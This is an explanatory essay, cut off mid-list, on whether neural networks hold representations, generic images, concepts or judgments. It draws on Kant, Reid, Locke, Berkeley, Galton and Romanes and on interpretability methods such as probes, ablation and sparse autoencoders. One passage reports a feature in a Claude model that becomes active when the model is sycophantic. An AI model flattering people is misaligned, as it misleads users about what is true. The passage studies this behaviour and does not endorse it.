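# Whether machine learning systems have images, concepts or judgments, and what follows for understanding and intentionality

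## What is the difference between a representation, an image, a concept and a judgment?

In philosophy and psychology, a concept is a general idea. The concept of a dog applies to every dog, and a thinker can combine it with other ideas. Machine learning researchers also use the word when they report that neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots, learn "concepts" such as fur, wheels or the colour red. The two uses overlap only partly. Philosophers have long distinguished concepts from sense impressions, mental images and judgments, and a state inside a network might resemble any of these. Which one it resembles bears on whether the network understands anything and whether its internal states are about things in the world. Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*.

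### One photograph of a dog

Suppose a system (a person, an animal or a program) receives a photograph of a brown dog. At least five different things might then be present in the system.

The least demanding case is a state that varies with dogs, such as an internal quantity that rises when the picture contains a dog and stays low otherwise. If the state also stands for dogs, so that it is wrong when a fox sets it off, it is a *representation*, an internal state that stands for something else and can be right or wrong about it. Variation alone is not enough, since the depth of a puddle varies with rainfall but cannot be wrong about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about networks: a mapping between a model's states and some state of affairs does not show that the model represents it, because two models can have similar internal geometry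 while responding to different properties of their input. Calling something a *bare representation* claims only that it is a representation. It need not be general, combine with anything, or assert anything.

The Victorian scientists Thomas Huxley and Francis Galton used the term *generic image* for a picture-like blend of many similar impressions, in which shared traits stand out and differences blur. A generic image of dogs might have a clear muzzle and four legs but a coat of no definite colour. It is richer than a bare representation because it is formed from many past cases and retains their common traits.

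A *concept* is a general idea that applies to an open class of cases and can combine with other ideas in thoughts. The class is open because it includes cases unlike any the system has met, so the concept of a dog covers a hairless or three-legged dog even if the system has never met one. The ability to combine adds more than this openness does. Someone with the concept can think that there is no dog in the room, or that the dog's owner is late, and it is hard to see how a blurred picture of an average dog could serve in either thought. Combining ideas also requires *binding*, which means joining represented items to specify which property belongs to which object. If the photograph shows a brown dog and a white cat, a system could represent brown, white, dog and cat without representing which animal is brown.

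To think something about the photograph, a system needs both the concept of a dog and the thought of this thing's being a dog. The content of that thought is a *proposition*, which is true or false and which a judgment affirms or denies. But a person can also have a proposition in mind without affirming or denying it, as when she wonders whether the shape in the hedge is a dog. A content held in this way is a *mere presentation*.

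A *judgment* is the act of taking a content to be true or false. Someone who wonders whether an animal is a dog and then judges that it is considers the same proposition throughout, but in judging she commits herself to its truth and so can be mistaken. Believing, wanting and supposing are also stances that one can take towards the same proposition, and such stances are called *propositional attitudes*.

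The phrase "bare representation" is ambiguous. It can mean a state that only stands for something, or a thought that someone has without assenting to it. If someone entertains the thought that the sun is smaller than the earth without believing it, the thought has all the structure of a belief and lacks only assent. A quantity that goes up when dogs appear may have none of that structure. Evidence for one kind of state is not evidence for the other, so it is best to keep "bare representation" for the simpler kind and call the unasserted thought a "mere presentation".

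### Older versions of these divisions

Immanuel Kant already sorted the kinds of representation in his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), in a passage that scholars call the "stepladder" and that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant* quotes in full. His broadest category is representation, which includes perceptions, or representations with consciousness. A perception that concerns only the subject's own condition is a sensation, and one that concerns an object is a cognition. Cognitions are either intuitions or concepts. An intuition relates immediately to a single object, such as this particular dog. A concept relates to its object indirectly, through "a mark, which can be common to many things", as barking is common to many dogs. Higher on the ladder are pure concepts, which originate in the understanding alone, and ideas of reason, such as the soul, whose objects no experience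 could present.

Kant's ladder does not match the five states one to one. He requires consciousness at the second step, but the definitions above do not mention it there. The ladder also leaves out judgment, which for Kant is something the mind does with representations. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the mind places a dog that it perceives under the concept of domestic animals.

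Thomas Reid distinguished thinking of something from judging it in two essays of 1785, now available in modernised English. In *Conception*, Reid (2006) uses the logicians' term *simple apprehension* for conceiving a thing without any belief about it. Anyone can conceive a winged horse or a mountain of gold without believing anything about it, though belief does require conception. Reid holds that simple apprehension is neither true nor false, because it neither affirms nor denies anything.

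Reid's best argument is in the companion essay, *Judgment* (2006). He points out that someone who understands the proposition that the sun is bigger than the earth also understands its denial, and can easily have both in mind at once, but cannot judge both to be true. So different rules apply to understanding and judging, even when their content is the same.

Reid's claim is compatible with defining a representation as something that can be right or wrong. A portrait can be a poor likeness even if nobody has asserted that the sitter looks like that. In the same way, a representation can fail to fit its object although the person who has it has made no error, as when someone merely entertains a false proposition. Reid explained ordinary talk of "false conceptions" along these lines. He thought people used the phrase to mean false opinions.

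Reid also separated judgment from testimony. A judgment can be silent, and people sometimes affirm what they do not judge to be so. He held that false testimony is a lie while a wrong judgment is only an error, but as far as he knew, every language expresses both testimony and judgment in the same kind of indicative sentence. The words "this is a dog" on a screen therefore do not show whether there is a judgment behind them.

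The five states cannot all be treated as separate steps. Reid himself thought that people need judgment to form general conceptions, because to generalise is to judge that some attribute does or can belong to many individuals. He saw that this threatens a regress, since every judgment needs a conception and every clear conception needs an earlier judgment. He answered that both begin weak and strengthen each other, and admitted that he could not say which came first. Scholastic writers disputed whether apprehension ever occurs without judgment. The manual *The First Principles of Knowledge* avoids the dispute by defining apprehension as the act of the mind "so far as" it neither affirms nor denies. This definition keeps apprehension distinct from judgment even if the two always occur together.

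### How a neural network works

A neural network consists of many simple units in layers. As Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, explains in a short primer, each unit does two things. It forms a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, and it passes the sum through a fixed function. In symbols, with inputs x₁ to xₙ:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

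The w's are the *weights*, and b is a constant specific to the unit. A common f leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The results go to the next layer, whose units do the same with their own weights.

After training, the weights stay fixed, but the *activations*, the numbers a network computes for one input, change with each photograph. Researchers usually treat a layer's activations as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A layer with 1,000 units produces 1,000 numbers for each photograph, and one can think of that list as a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions.

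Training sets the network's weights, which start out arbitrary. The network processes an example and produces an answer, and a formula called the loss measures how bad the answer is. The learning algorithm, typically a form of gradient descent, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to further examples. People design this procedure, but they don't write a rule for recognising dogs, and they have to find out afterwards what the network has learned.

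An image classifier takes in the brightness and colour values of the pixels and outputs one score for each label. Suppose the labels are dog, cat and cow and the scores are 4, 2 and 0. The usual final step raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities of 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent. Freiesleben argues that what networks demonstrably learn is an estimate of how probable each label is given the input. Whether a high probability for "dog" amounts to a judgment is a separate question.

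Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, retells the familiar account of what the layers of a deep neural network do. Early layers detect colours and textures, middle layers combine these into eyes, ears and fur, and the last layer combines those into animals. He thinks this account needs checking and that the available ways of checking it are weak.

To process text with a language model, a program first cuts it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a vector. Most current models are transformers, in which every layer adds its results to a running vector at each position in the text. One part of the layer, the attention mechanism, brings in information from other positions, so the vector for "it" can include information from an earlier "dog". Another part transforms the vector at each position separately. At the end, the model gives a probability to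 every token that might come next. During training, the loss is large when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually follows. To write, the program picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Researchers who study the inside of such systems look for *features*, which are directions or units in activation space that respond to some property of the input. They often look for directions because single units can be hard to interpret. Räz, for example, mentions one that responds to both cats and cars. A direction is a fixed pattern across many units. Researchers measure how strongly it is present by multiplying each number in the activation vector by the matching number in the pattern and adding the products. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "feature" more strictly, for a structure that corresponds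 to a concept and also influences what the model does. On the looser definition, not every feature is a concept.

Two tools recur in this research. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a network's activations. They might record the activations for a thousand photographs with dogs and a thousand without, and train the probe to tell the two sets apart. If it succeeds on new photographs, the activations carry information about dogs, though the network may not use it. An *intervention* is a change researchers make to the activations to see how the output changes. If removing the direction that the probe found leaves the network unable to recognise dogs, the network was relying on that direction.

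### What machine learning papers call a concept

In some papers a concept is a label that human annotators supply. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a supervised approach in which people annotate the training examples with concepts and the network learns to predict these annotations as a step toward its final answer.

Elsewhere, "concept" means what a single unit in a network detects. Network Dissection, a method Räz reviews, compares the image region that most strongly activates a unit with regions that a separate program has already labelled. Researchers used it to find the concept "airplane" in a network trained only to recognise scenes, such as airfields and hangars.

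A concept can also be a direction in a network's activation space. To use the method TCAV, a user collects pictures that show something, such as stripes, and random pictures as counterexamples. TCAV finds the flat boundary that best separates the network's activations for the two sets. The vector perpendicular to this boundary is the "concept activation vector".

A concept can also be a cluster of activations. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced an algorithm that automatically extracts visual concepts from a network. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) describes work of this kind, in which researchers group similar activations and call the groups "concepts".

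These four are not the only uses of "concept". *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) uses the word for single neurons, directions in activation space, and curved regions of that space. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) places concepts outside the network, as hidden variables such as tense or sentiment in the process that produced the text. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) collects several definitions, including a notion that can be described in ordinary language, a meaningful region of an image, and a logical predicate.

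Barez and colleagues complain that the field uses "concept" and "feature" inconsistently. They define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different contexts, and they include "a dog" among their examples. The definition requires the unit to recur but not to combine with others in a thought, so a generic image of dogs that came up whenever a dog appeared would satisfy it.

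Freiesleben, who found researchers vague about what it means for a network to represent a human concept, proposes two conditions. The relevant part of the model must be active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or altering that part must remove or change the concept's effect on the model's predictions. These conditions are useful because researchers can test both, but he deliberately leaves aside how concepts combine. Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, focuses on this. She argues that human concepts are structured and compositional, while nothing in the design of a language model requires its features to combine systematically. She adds that when researchers repeat the training from a different random start, one popular extraction method finds only a fraction of the same features. Her paper argues for building explicit concepts into future models, but leaves open what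 it means for a model to represent a concept.

Räz raises a difficulty for any method that works from examples. Examples show which things fall under a concept, but they do not fix its meaning. An image region that contains an aeroplane also contains a tube with wings, and the unit that responds to it might be tracking either. Similarly, a unit that becomes active for dogs, and whose removal ruins the network's ability to recognise them, passes both of Freiesleben's conditions. It could do so whether it held a blend of the dogs in the training pictures or a general idea of dogs that was available for other thoughts. Neither condition tests whether the network takes anything to be true.

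## When does an internal state of a neural network represent anything?

Even the weakest claim on the list, that a state is a bare representation, needs evidence. Machine learning papers often call any activations between input and output a "representation", and in that sense every network has representations. Philosophers of cognitive science reserve the word for internal states that help explain why a system succeeds or fails at something. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) works out how to test language models for representations in the philosophers' sense.

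One of Harding's examples is BERT, an early language model, further trained to mark sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Suppose it wrongly marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher explains the mistake by saying that the model treats "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation assumes that something inside BERT stands for being a verb. Harding proposes three conditions for such a claim. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property for some input.

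Harding collects these conditions from existing accounts and offers them as building blocks rather than a complete theory. Freiesleben's two conditions correspond roughly to Harding's information and use conditions, but he has no counterpart to misrepresentation.

### Testing for information

Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a strict definition by the philosopher Fred Dretske, on which a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability of its being so is 1. Information in this sense can never be false, so it leaves no room for misrepresentation if representing is just carrying information. Harding uses a statistical notion instead. Activations carry information about a property to the extent that knowing them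 reduces uncertainty about it:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here Z is the property, h is the activation vector and H is uncertainty, measured in bits. If half the sentences in a collection have a singular subject and half a plural one, H(Z) is 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains once the activations are known, H(Z | h), is hard to calculate for a real network, but it can't be higher than a probe's expected loss. A probe with an expected loss of 0.4 bits therefore shows that the activations carry at least 0.6 bits about whether the subject is singular.

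The most common kind of probe is linear. For a property with two values, it calculates

p(singular) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w·h is the weighted sum of the activations. Suppose a layer has only two units and training has given the probe the weights w = (2, −1) and b = 0. For a sentence with the activations (1.5, 1), the sum is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2, and the probe gives a probability of 88 per cent that the subject is singular. For the activations (0.5, 2) the sum is −1 and the probability is 27 per cent.

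Chalmers (2025) summarises one objection in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* as "correlations are cheap". Activations preserve most of what was in the input, so a powerful enough probe can compute a property that the network itself never computes. A probe can also memorise the usual labels for particular words. If "walk" is usually a verb in the training sentences, the probe can learn to output "verb" whenever it detects that word, without any information about the word's role in the sentence.

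Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to deal with this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the recipe in two steps. The researchers assign every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might become an adjective, and then relabel the whole text accordingly. Because these labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn them only by memorising words. The researchers then compute

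selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95 per cent on real parts of speech and 70 per cent on random ones has a selectivity of 25 points, the difference between the two scores. One that scores 96 and 92 has a selectivity of only 4 points, so its high accuracy shows very little. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. They also found that probes on one layer of ELMo, an early language model, were about as accurate on parts of speech as probes on a random baseline but much more selective, so accuracy alone would hardly have distinguished the trained layer from the random baseline.

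Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. Others doubt that the control task isolates what the probe learns by itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task gives each word a single label, whereas real words are ambiguous ("walk" is also a noun), so it can be trivially easy and unlike language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Accuracy on the random labels fell sharply when the experimenters replaced the trained model with a random one, so part of that accuracy came from the model's activations. Control tasks are a reasonable way to address the worry about memorising, but even a perfectly selective probe would not show that the network uses the information.

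### Testing for use

Interventions are the test for use. In the two-unit example, researchers can remove everything the probe responds to by subtracting the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

This turns (1.5, 1) into (0.7, 1.4), for which the sum is 0 and the probe gives 50 per cent. Researchers call this removal *ablation*. Suppose that, after "The man with the children", the network gave "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If it relies on the removed information to predict the verb, ablation should move both probabilities towards 50 per cent.

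Harding requires the output to get worse in the expected way. Suppose that after the ablation the network gives "was" a probability of 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent. Its prediction may score worse on the task, but it still favours the singular verb, so the result is no evidence that the network was using the information about grammatical number.

The later layers also may not extract the information the way the probe does. Harding therefore asks for an intervention that increases the uncertainty of every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers. Researchers can approximate this by training a linear probe, removing its direction, training another on what remains, and repeating until no linear probe succeeds. A non-linear probe can sometimes still recover the property.

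Ablation can also remove too much. The same activations carry information about many properties, so an intervention meant to remove information about grammatical number might also scramble information about which noun goes with which verb. The output would then get worse because of that damage, not because the number information was lost. Harding proposes training probes for other properties and checking that their outputs stay roughly the same after the intervention. Researchers can also compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size. Neither check covers every property, and when two properties nearly always occur together, it may be impossible to change one without the other. Harding accepts that in some such cases it is indeterminate which of the two the activations represent.

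Interventions in early layers are harder to interpret. When information about a property is removed, later parts of the network may compensate and hide the effect, or the altered activations may be so unlike normal ones that the network behaves strangely for unrelated reasons. Evidence that the network uses the information can therefore be stronger or weaker.

### Testing for misrepresentation

The BERT example shows how Harding tests for error. Researchers push the activations for "waltzes" until the probes classify it as a noun, and leave everything else as nearly unchanged as they can. If BERT then gives a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word. (In the two-unit example, subtracting the part along w twice instead of once gives (−0.1, 1.8), and the probe's probability of "singular" falls from 88 to 12 per cent.)

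Misrepresenting something is different from not representing it. If BERT's activations carried no information about parts of speech, there would be no representation to correct, and its mistake about the waltzes would need another explanation.

The test needs a standard of correctness, and Harding gets one by stipulating the network's task. A state set off by a fox misrepresents the fox if the task is to pick out dogs, but is correct if the task is to pick out animals with pointed muzzles. Her notion of representation is relative to a task that somebody has specified. She sets aside whether anything could settle what a network's states are about without an interpreter, which is the subject of theories of content.

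Some philosophers would drop the misrepresentation condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts an information condition nearly identical to Harding's and conditions close to her use condition, but argues that a list for diagnosing representations does not need misrepresentation. Chalmers thinks that a good theory of content must allow for error, but that the possibility of error does not itself help determine what a state represents. The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to, because once a task is specified, a state that the network uses for it will lead to an error on some input unless the state is infallible. The condition still matters to the definition, because a state that could not be wrong about anything would not represent anything more than the puddle does.

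### Human concepts in single units

Much of the early work on image networks looked for representations in single units. Network Dissection, which produced the "airplane" example, measures how closely a unit's most active region matches a labelled region by dividing the area the two regions share by the total area they cover together.

Freiesleben found the scores unimpressive. The best units displayed in the original study scored only about 30 per cent. Two regions of 100 pixels each get that score if they share 46 pixels. The study's threshold for counting a unit as a concept detector was 4 per cent, which the same regions would reach with only 8 shared pixels. Even in the network rated most interpretable, few units passed this threshold, and only about a quarter of the concepts in the dataset matched any unit. The matches were also not one to one, since up to 37 units in that network matched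 "airplane".

These scores measure only what information the units carry. A follow-up study by the same research group tested whether the network uses the units by removing some of them. Overall performance hardly changed, and performance on the affected class fell by about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm to the network's ability to recognise aeroplanes. This extrapolation could be wrong if the units can substitute for one another. He also cites experiments in which training reduced units' tendency to respond to one class more than to others, which sometimes improved the networks' performance. He concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts, along with others that humans don't use, but that they don't store them in individual units.

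In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) raises doubts about these methods that better scores would not remove. He borrows an argument from the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen and compares Network Dissection to choosing the best explanation from a bad lot. Its program for labelling pictures has a fixed list of concepts, and the method reports the best match on that list even if the network is responding to something else. People who inspect the pictures themselves can go beyond the list, but they tend to find concepts they already have.

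Räz still thinks the methods provide evidence that networks learn relations between concepts, such as that cats and dogs share fur and paws. He suggests applying several methods to the same network because he expects agreement between methods with different weaknesses to be more trustworthy than any one method. But agreement would not help much against an error that all the methods share, and every method he reviews relies at some point on people recognising a concept in examples or pictures.

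### Directions and superposition

If single units don't represent properties, directions in activation space may. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, networks encode properties as directions, and later layers decode them in a roughly linear way. The activation for a polite French sentence about cooking would then be approximately a weighted sum of the French, politeness and cooking directions. Harding notes evidence for linear decoding even in highly non-linear networks, but she treats linearity as an assumption that evidence about a particular model could overturn. If the assumption fails for some property, a linear probe can miss information that the network uses.

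A space of 10,000 dimensions has room for only 10,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly needs to represent many more properties than that. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the *superposition* hypothesis, which says that networks represent the extra properties by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. If so, a single unit contributes to many directions, which would explain why some units respond to both cats and cars.

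A small case shows how this can work. Take a layer with two units and three properties, A, B and C, whose directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A is present, the activation is (1, 0). Multiplying it by each direction gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative readings to zero leaves only the reading for A, which is correct. If A and B are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right properties show up at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel out to (0, 0) and none of them can be read. Two units can therefore carry three properties if the properties rarely occur together.

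Interference is much smaller in spaces with many dimensions. Two random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.01. With 100 properties present, each at strength 1, the interference in any one reading is about 0.1, which is small enough to ignore. If 34 million were present at once, the interference would be about 58 and the reading would be useless. Superposition therefore depends on *sparsity*, meaning that only a few of the possible properties are present in any one input.

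### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only the properties that someone thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small additional network with two layers that searches for directions without using labels. It relies on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of the kind just described, and it works in the following steps.

1. It takes in an activation vector x from the model under study, for example one with 10,000 numbers.
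2. Its first layer, the encoder, computes a much longer list, f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), with one number for each candidate feature. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and most entries end up as zero.
3. Its second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector from this list, x̂ = W₂f + b₂. Each column of W₂ is a direction, so the rebuilt vector is a weighted sum of the few directions whose features are active, plus a constant.
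4. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …) small. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises having many active features. The researchers choose λ, which sets the balance between the two.

For the triangle, a successful autoencoder would turn the two numbers (1, 0) into the three numbers (1, 0, 0), which directly indicate that A is present and B and C are not. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each feature most strongly and try to identify what those inputs have in common.

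The best-known application is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024), which studied Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's leading language models. Chalmers reports that the largest autoencoder had 34 million features, of which only around 100 were active at a time. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, but Claude did the interpreting, which Chalmers finds questionable. One feature was active for both passages about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When the researchers amplified this feature, Claude began to talk obsessively about the bridge.

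This feature comes closer to what Freiesleben asked for than the airplane units do. It responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both words and pictures, and changing it changes the output in ways related to the bridge. But other bridges can also activate it. That might be an error, or the feature might represent something broader than the Golden Gate Bridge, depending on the task one assigns to it. The collection also had gaps, since only just over half of the 32 London boroughs had a feature of their own.

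Anthropic announced that it had identified how Claude represents "millions of concepts", but later work casts doubt on the count. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across different starts. They saw the same pattern in three language models, and a newer type of autoencoder shared fewer features across starts than the older type described above. They concluded that the features are a useful way of dividing up activation space but should not count as a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

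Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur carry most of the signal needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features matter little individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text, but they are not just noise. In an artificial test case with a known answer, different autoencoders recovered the same small region of activation space but divided it up differently. Similarly, two surveyors can describe the same plane using different axes, one measuring distances north and east and the other north-east and north-west.

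Researchers also get different features when they change the size of the autoencoder, because one feature in a smaller autoencoder may split into several in a larger one. Williams and colleagues question whether there must be one true decomposition, and suggest judging a decomposition by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention. Harding's conditions don't require a unique decomposition, so a direction can represent something even if another analysis divides the space differently. Claims about how many concepts a model has are harder to defend, because the number depends partly on the researcher's choices and on chance.

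### Features that may not stand for anything

Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the model and for the property it stands for. Philosophers call these the *vehicle* and the *content* of a representation, which differ as the word "road" differs from a road. If a researcher labels a direction "sycophancy" because it is active in sycophantic situations, readers can mistake the label for the direction's content when it only describes when the direction is active.

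Chalmers discusses a feature from the Claude study that is active when the model is being sycophantic. A person can flatter others without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept. Similarly, the feature may mark a disposition to behave sycophantically, and the model may have no concept of sycophancy. Chalmers allows that the concept may also be active, for instance if the model has an explicit goal of being sycophantic, but he does not think the published results show this.

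Pictures and descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge activate the Golden Gate feature, which makes it more likely that the feature represents the bridge. If we knew only that amplifying the feature makes the model talk about the bridge, the feature could equally be part of a disposition to talk about it. We therefore have to test both what information a state carries and how the model uses it.

### Which networks meet the conditions?

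An ordinary image classifier meets all three conditions in at least one place, and showing this takes no difficult experiment. Its final score for "dog" carries information about whether the picture shows a dog, the program uses the score to choose a label, and a fox can make the score wrongly high. Trained language models very probably meet the conditions for some properties too. For example, when researchers change the internal states of a model trained on a board game to encode a different board, the model's moves change to suit that board. Harding finds it compelling that current models represent linguistic properties, though her argument does not depend on this claim. A network with random weights can pass a test for information, as the ELMo comparison suggests, but it has not learned to use that information for any task.

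The conditions are easy to meet outside machine learning too. Chalmers thinks that even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature. In an old-fashioned one, a metal strip bends as the room warms, which switches off the heating. A lamp placed too close can make the strip bend even in a cold room. So the strip carries information about the temperature, the thermostat uses that information, and the strip can misrepresent the temperature. Nobody would conclude that the thermostat has a general idea of warmth or could wonder whether the room is cold. Harding accordingly limits her claims to what a system's components represent and not what the system as a whole thinks.

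## Is a blend of many images a general idea?

A person sees only particular dogs and triangles, but can think about dogs and triangles in general. John Locke and his successors held that the mind gets its general ideas from particular ones, but they disagreed about how. Later, photographers could combine several faces on one plate to make a portrait of nobody in particular. Thomas Huxley and Francis Galton thought that at least the simpler general ideas are blends of this kind. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), replied that a blurred picture is no more general than a sharp one.

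### Locke's triangle and Berkeley's objection

Locke called the process abstraction. *How Do Ideas Become General in their Signification?* (Tillas, 2014) explains that, on Locke's account, someone who has seen chalk and snow notices what they share and leaves out the rest, such as time, place and shape. What remains is the idea of whiteness, which also applies to white things she has not yet seen.

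In his best-known example, Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither right-angled nor oblique, and neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once". Taken literally, this is a contradiction. Tillas suggests a more charitable reading, in which the idea leaves out every feature on which triangles differ and can therefore represent all of them. The description "closed figure with three straight sides" does this, since it doesn't specify the angles. But Locke seems to have thought of ideas as images, and it is hard to see how a picture of a triangle could leave its angles unspecified.

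George Berkeley made this objection in 1710, in passages that James quotes. Berkeley could imagine a hand apart from its body, but any hand he imagined had a particular shape and colour. He could not imagine a man of no particular height, or a motion neither swift nor slow. He asked readers to look for Locke's triangle in their own minds. He also could not believe that children must combine "numberless inconsistencies" to form general ideas before they can talk about their sweets and toys.

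Berkeley proposed that an idea that is particular in itself becomes general when someone makes it stand for all other ideas of the same sort. For example, to prove that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, a geometer might draw a triangle with angles of 50, 60 and 70 degrees, and then a line through the top corner parallel to the base. Copies of the two base angles appear on either side of the top angle, and the three together make a straight line. The triangle on the page has definite angles, but no step of the proof depends on their sizes, so the proof holds for every triangle.

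David Hume took a similar view. In Tillas's illustration, the idea of a red ball is a single image that can be used to represent red balls on one occasion, balls of any colour on another, and red things of any shape on a third.

This avoids the impossible triangle, but it doesn't explain how a mind makes one image stand for others, or what determines which others are of the same sort. Locke faces a related problem. Tillas points out that a person has to group white things together before she can compare them, and the obvious way to group them is to have the idea of white already.

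### Six faces on one plate

Huxley, in a short book on Hume, described a process that blends several experiences into one idea without deliberate comparison. James reprints the passage. Suppose a person has several experiences, each with ten elements, of which six are always the same and four vary. Repetition strengthens the six. The varying elements gain no strength, and because they all tend to come back at once, they neutralise one another. The resulting idea is vivid in six respects and vague in the rest.

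Huxley compared this to a photograph of six sitters, each exposed on the same plate for a sixth of the time one portrait needs. He thought ideas formed this way are what people call abstract or general ideas, and that children have them before they can speak. But he conceded that Berkeley's account largely fits the more abstract ideas and those people form after learning a language.

Galton, a statistician and cousin of Charles Darwin, had worked out how to make these photographs. *Composite Photographs and the Quest for Generality* (Ambrosio, 2016) describes his method, which Galton first presented in 1877. He brought the portraits to the same size, lined them up so that the eyes coincided, and gave each an equal share of the exposure, so eight portraits in an 80-second exposure got ten seconds each. Some of his early composites combined photographs of convicts, and he hoped the method would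 reveal criminal and racial types, as part of his programme of eugenics.

If the plate simply adds up the light it receives, the brightness of each point in a composite of six faces is the average of the six portraits at that point:

composite brightness = (b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄ + b₅ + b₆) / 6

Suppose a point on the cheek has a brightness of 200 in five of the portraits and 80 in the sixth, because the sixth sitter has a scar there. The composite's brightness at that point is the average, (5 × 200 + 80) / 6 = 180, so the scar only slightly darkens the cheek that the other five sitters share. But three portraits at 240 and three at 120 would also average 180, as would six portraits at 180. Nobody could tell from this point alone which set the photographer had started with.

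In his 1879 lecture *Generic Images*, Galton said that people base their general impressions on blended memories, and he offered composites as a model of those memories. He argued that composites resemble a whole statistical table, not only the averages in its bottom line. He called them "real generalisations" because they include all the material, and held that the blur in their outlines measures how far individuals tend to depart from the type.

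He was partly right about the blur. For example, a row of points might cross the edge of the jaw in six portraits, with a brightness of 200 on the face and 80 on the background. The jaw ends after the third point in one portrait, after the fourth in four, and after the fifth in one. The composite then has the values 200, 180, 100 and 80 from the third point to the sixth. Anyone who knows the brightness of the face and the background can work out from this blurred edge how many jaws ended after each point.

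However, a composite doesn't record which features occur together. Suppose that three of six sitters have both a moustache and spectacles, and the other three have neither. In a second group of six, three men have only a moustache and three have only spectacles. Both composites will show a moustache and spectacles at half strength, so the second will look like a man with both, even though no man in that group has both.

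Blending also fails to produce Locke's triangle. Suppose three triangles share a base, with the top corner above the left end in the first, the middle in the second and the right end in the third. A composite photograph of them would show three faint, overlapping triangles. Averaging the positions of their corners would instead give one sharp isosceles triangle.

Somebody had to decide whose portraits belonged together before the camera could average them. So although Ambrosio reads Galton as shifting the burden of generalising from the observer to the camera, Galton shifted only part of it. In a passage that Pearson reproduces in *Life of Francis Galton*, Galton warned that badly sorted portraits give "monstrous composites". He thought that minds often make the same mistake, and that mental blends are blurrier than photographic ones.

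So the problem of grouping comes back, though in a milder form than for Locke. Galton supposed that a blended memory forms when a single cause excites several groups of brain elements together. A new dog might excite the traces of earlier dogs just by looking like them, without any prior idea of a dog. This is plausible where the likeness is obvious, but less so for the likeness between two debts.

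### Romanes's recepts

George Romanes, a biologist who studied animal minds, wanted to show that the human mind could have evolved from them. Some of his contemporaries credited animals and infants with general ideas and others denied that they had any. Romanes, in *Mental Evolution in Man* (1888), thought that they were arguing partly about words, because psychology had no name for the territory between the memory of one thing and a named general idea. He called an idea of this middle kind a *recept* and arranged ideas in a series:

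- Memories of *percepts* are ideas of particular things, such as one araucaria tree that somebody saw.
- *Recepts*, or generic ideas, are blends that form by themselves from many similar percepts.
- *Concepts* are general ideas that the mind fixes by means of a name.

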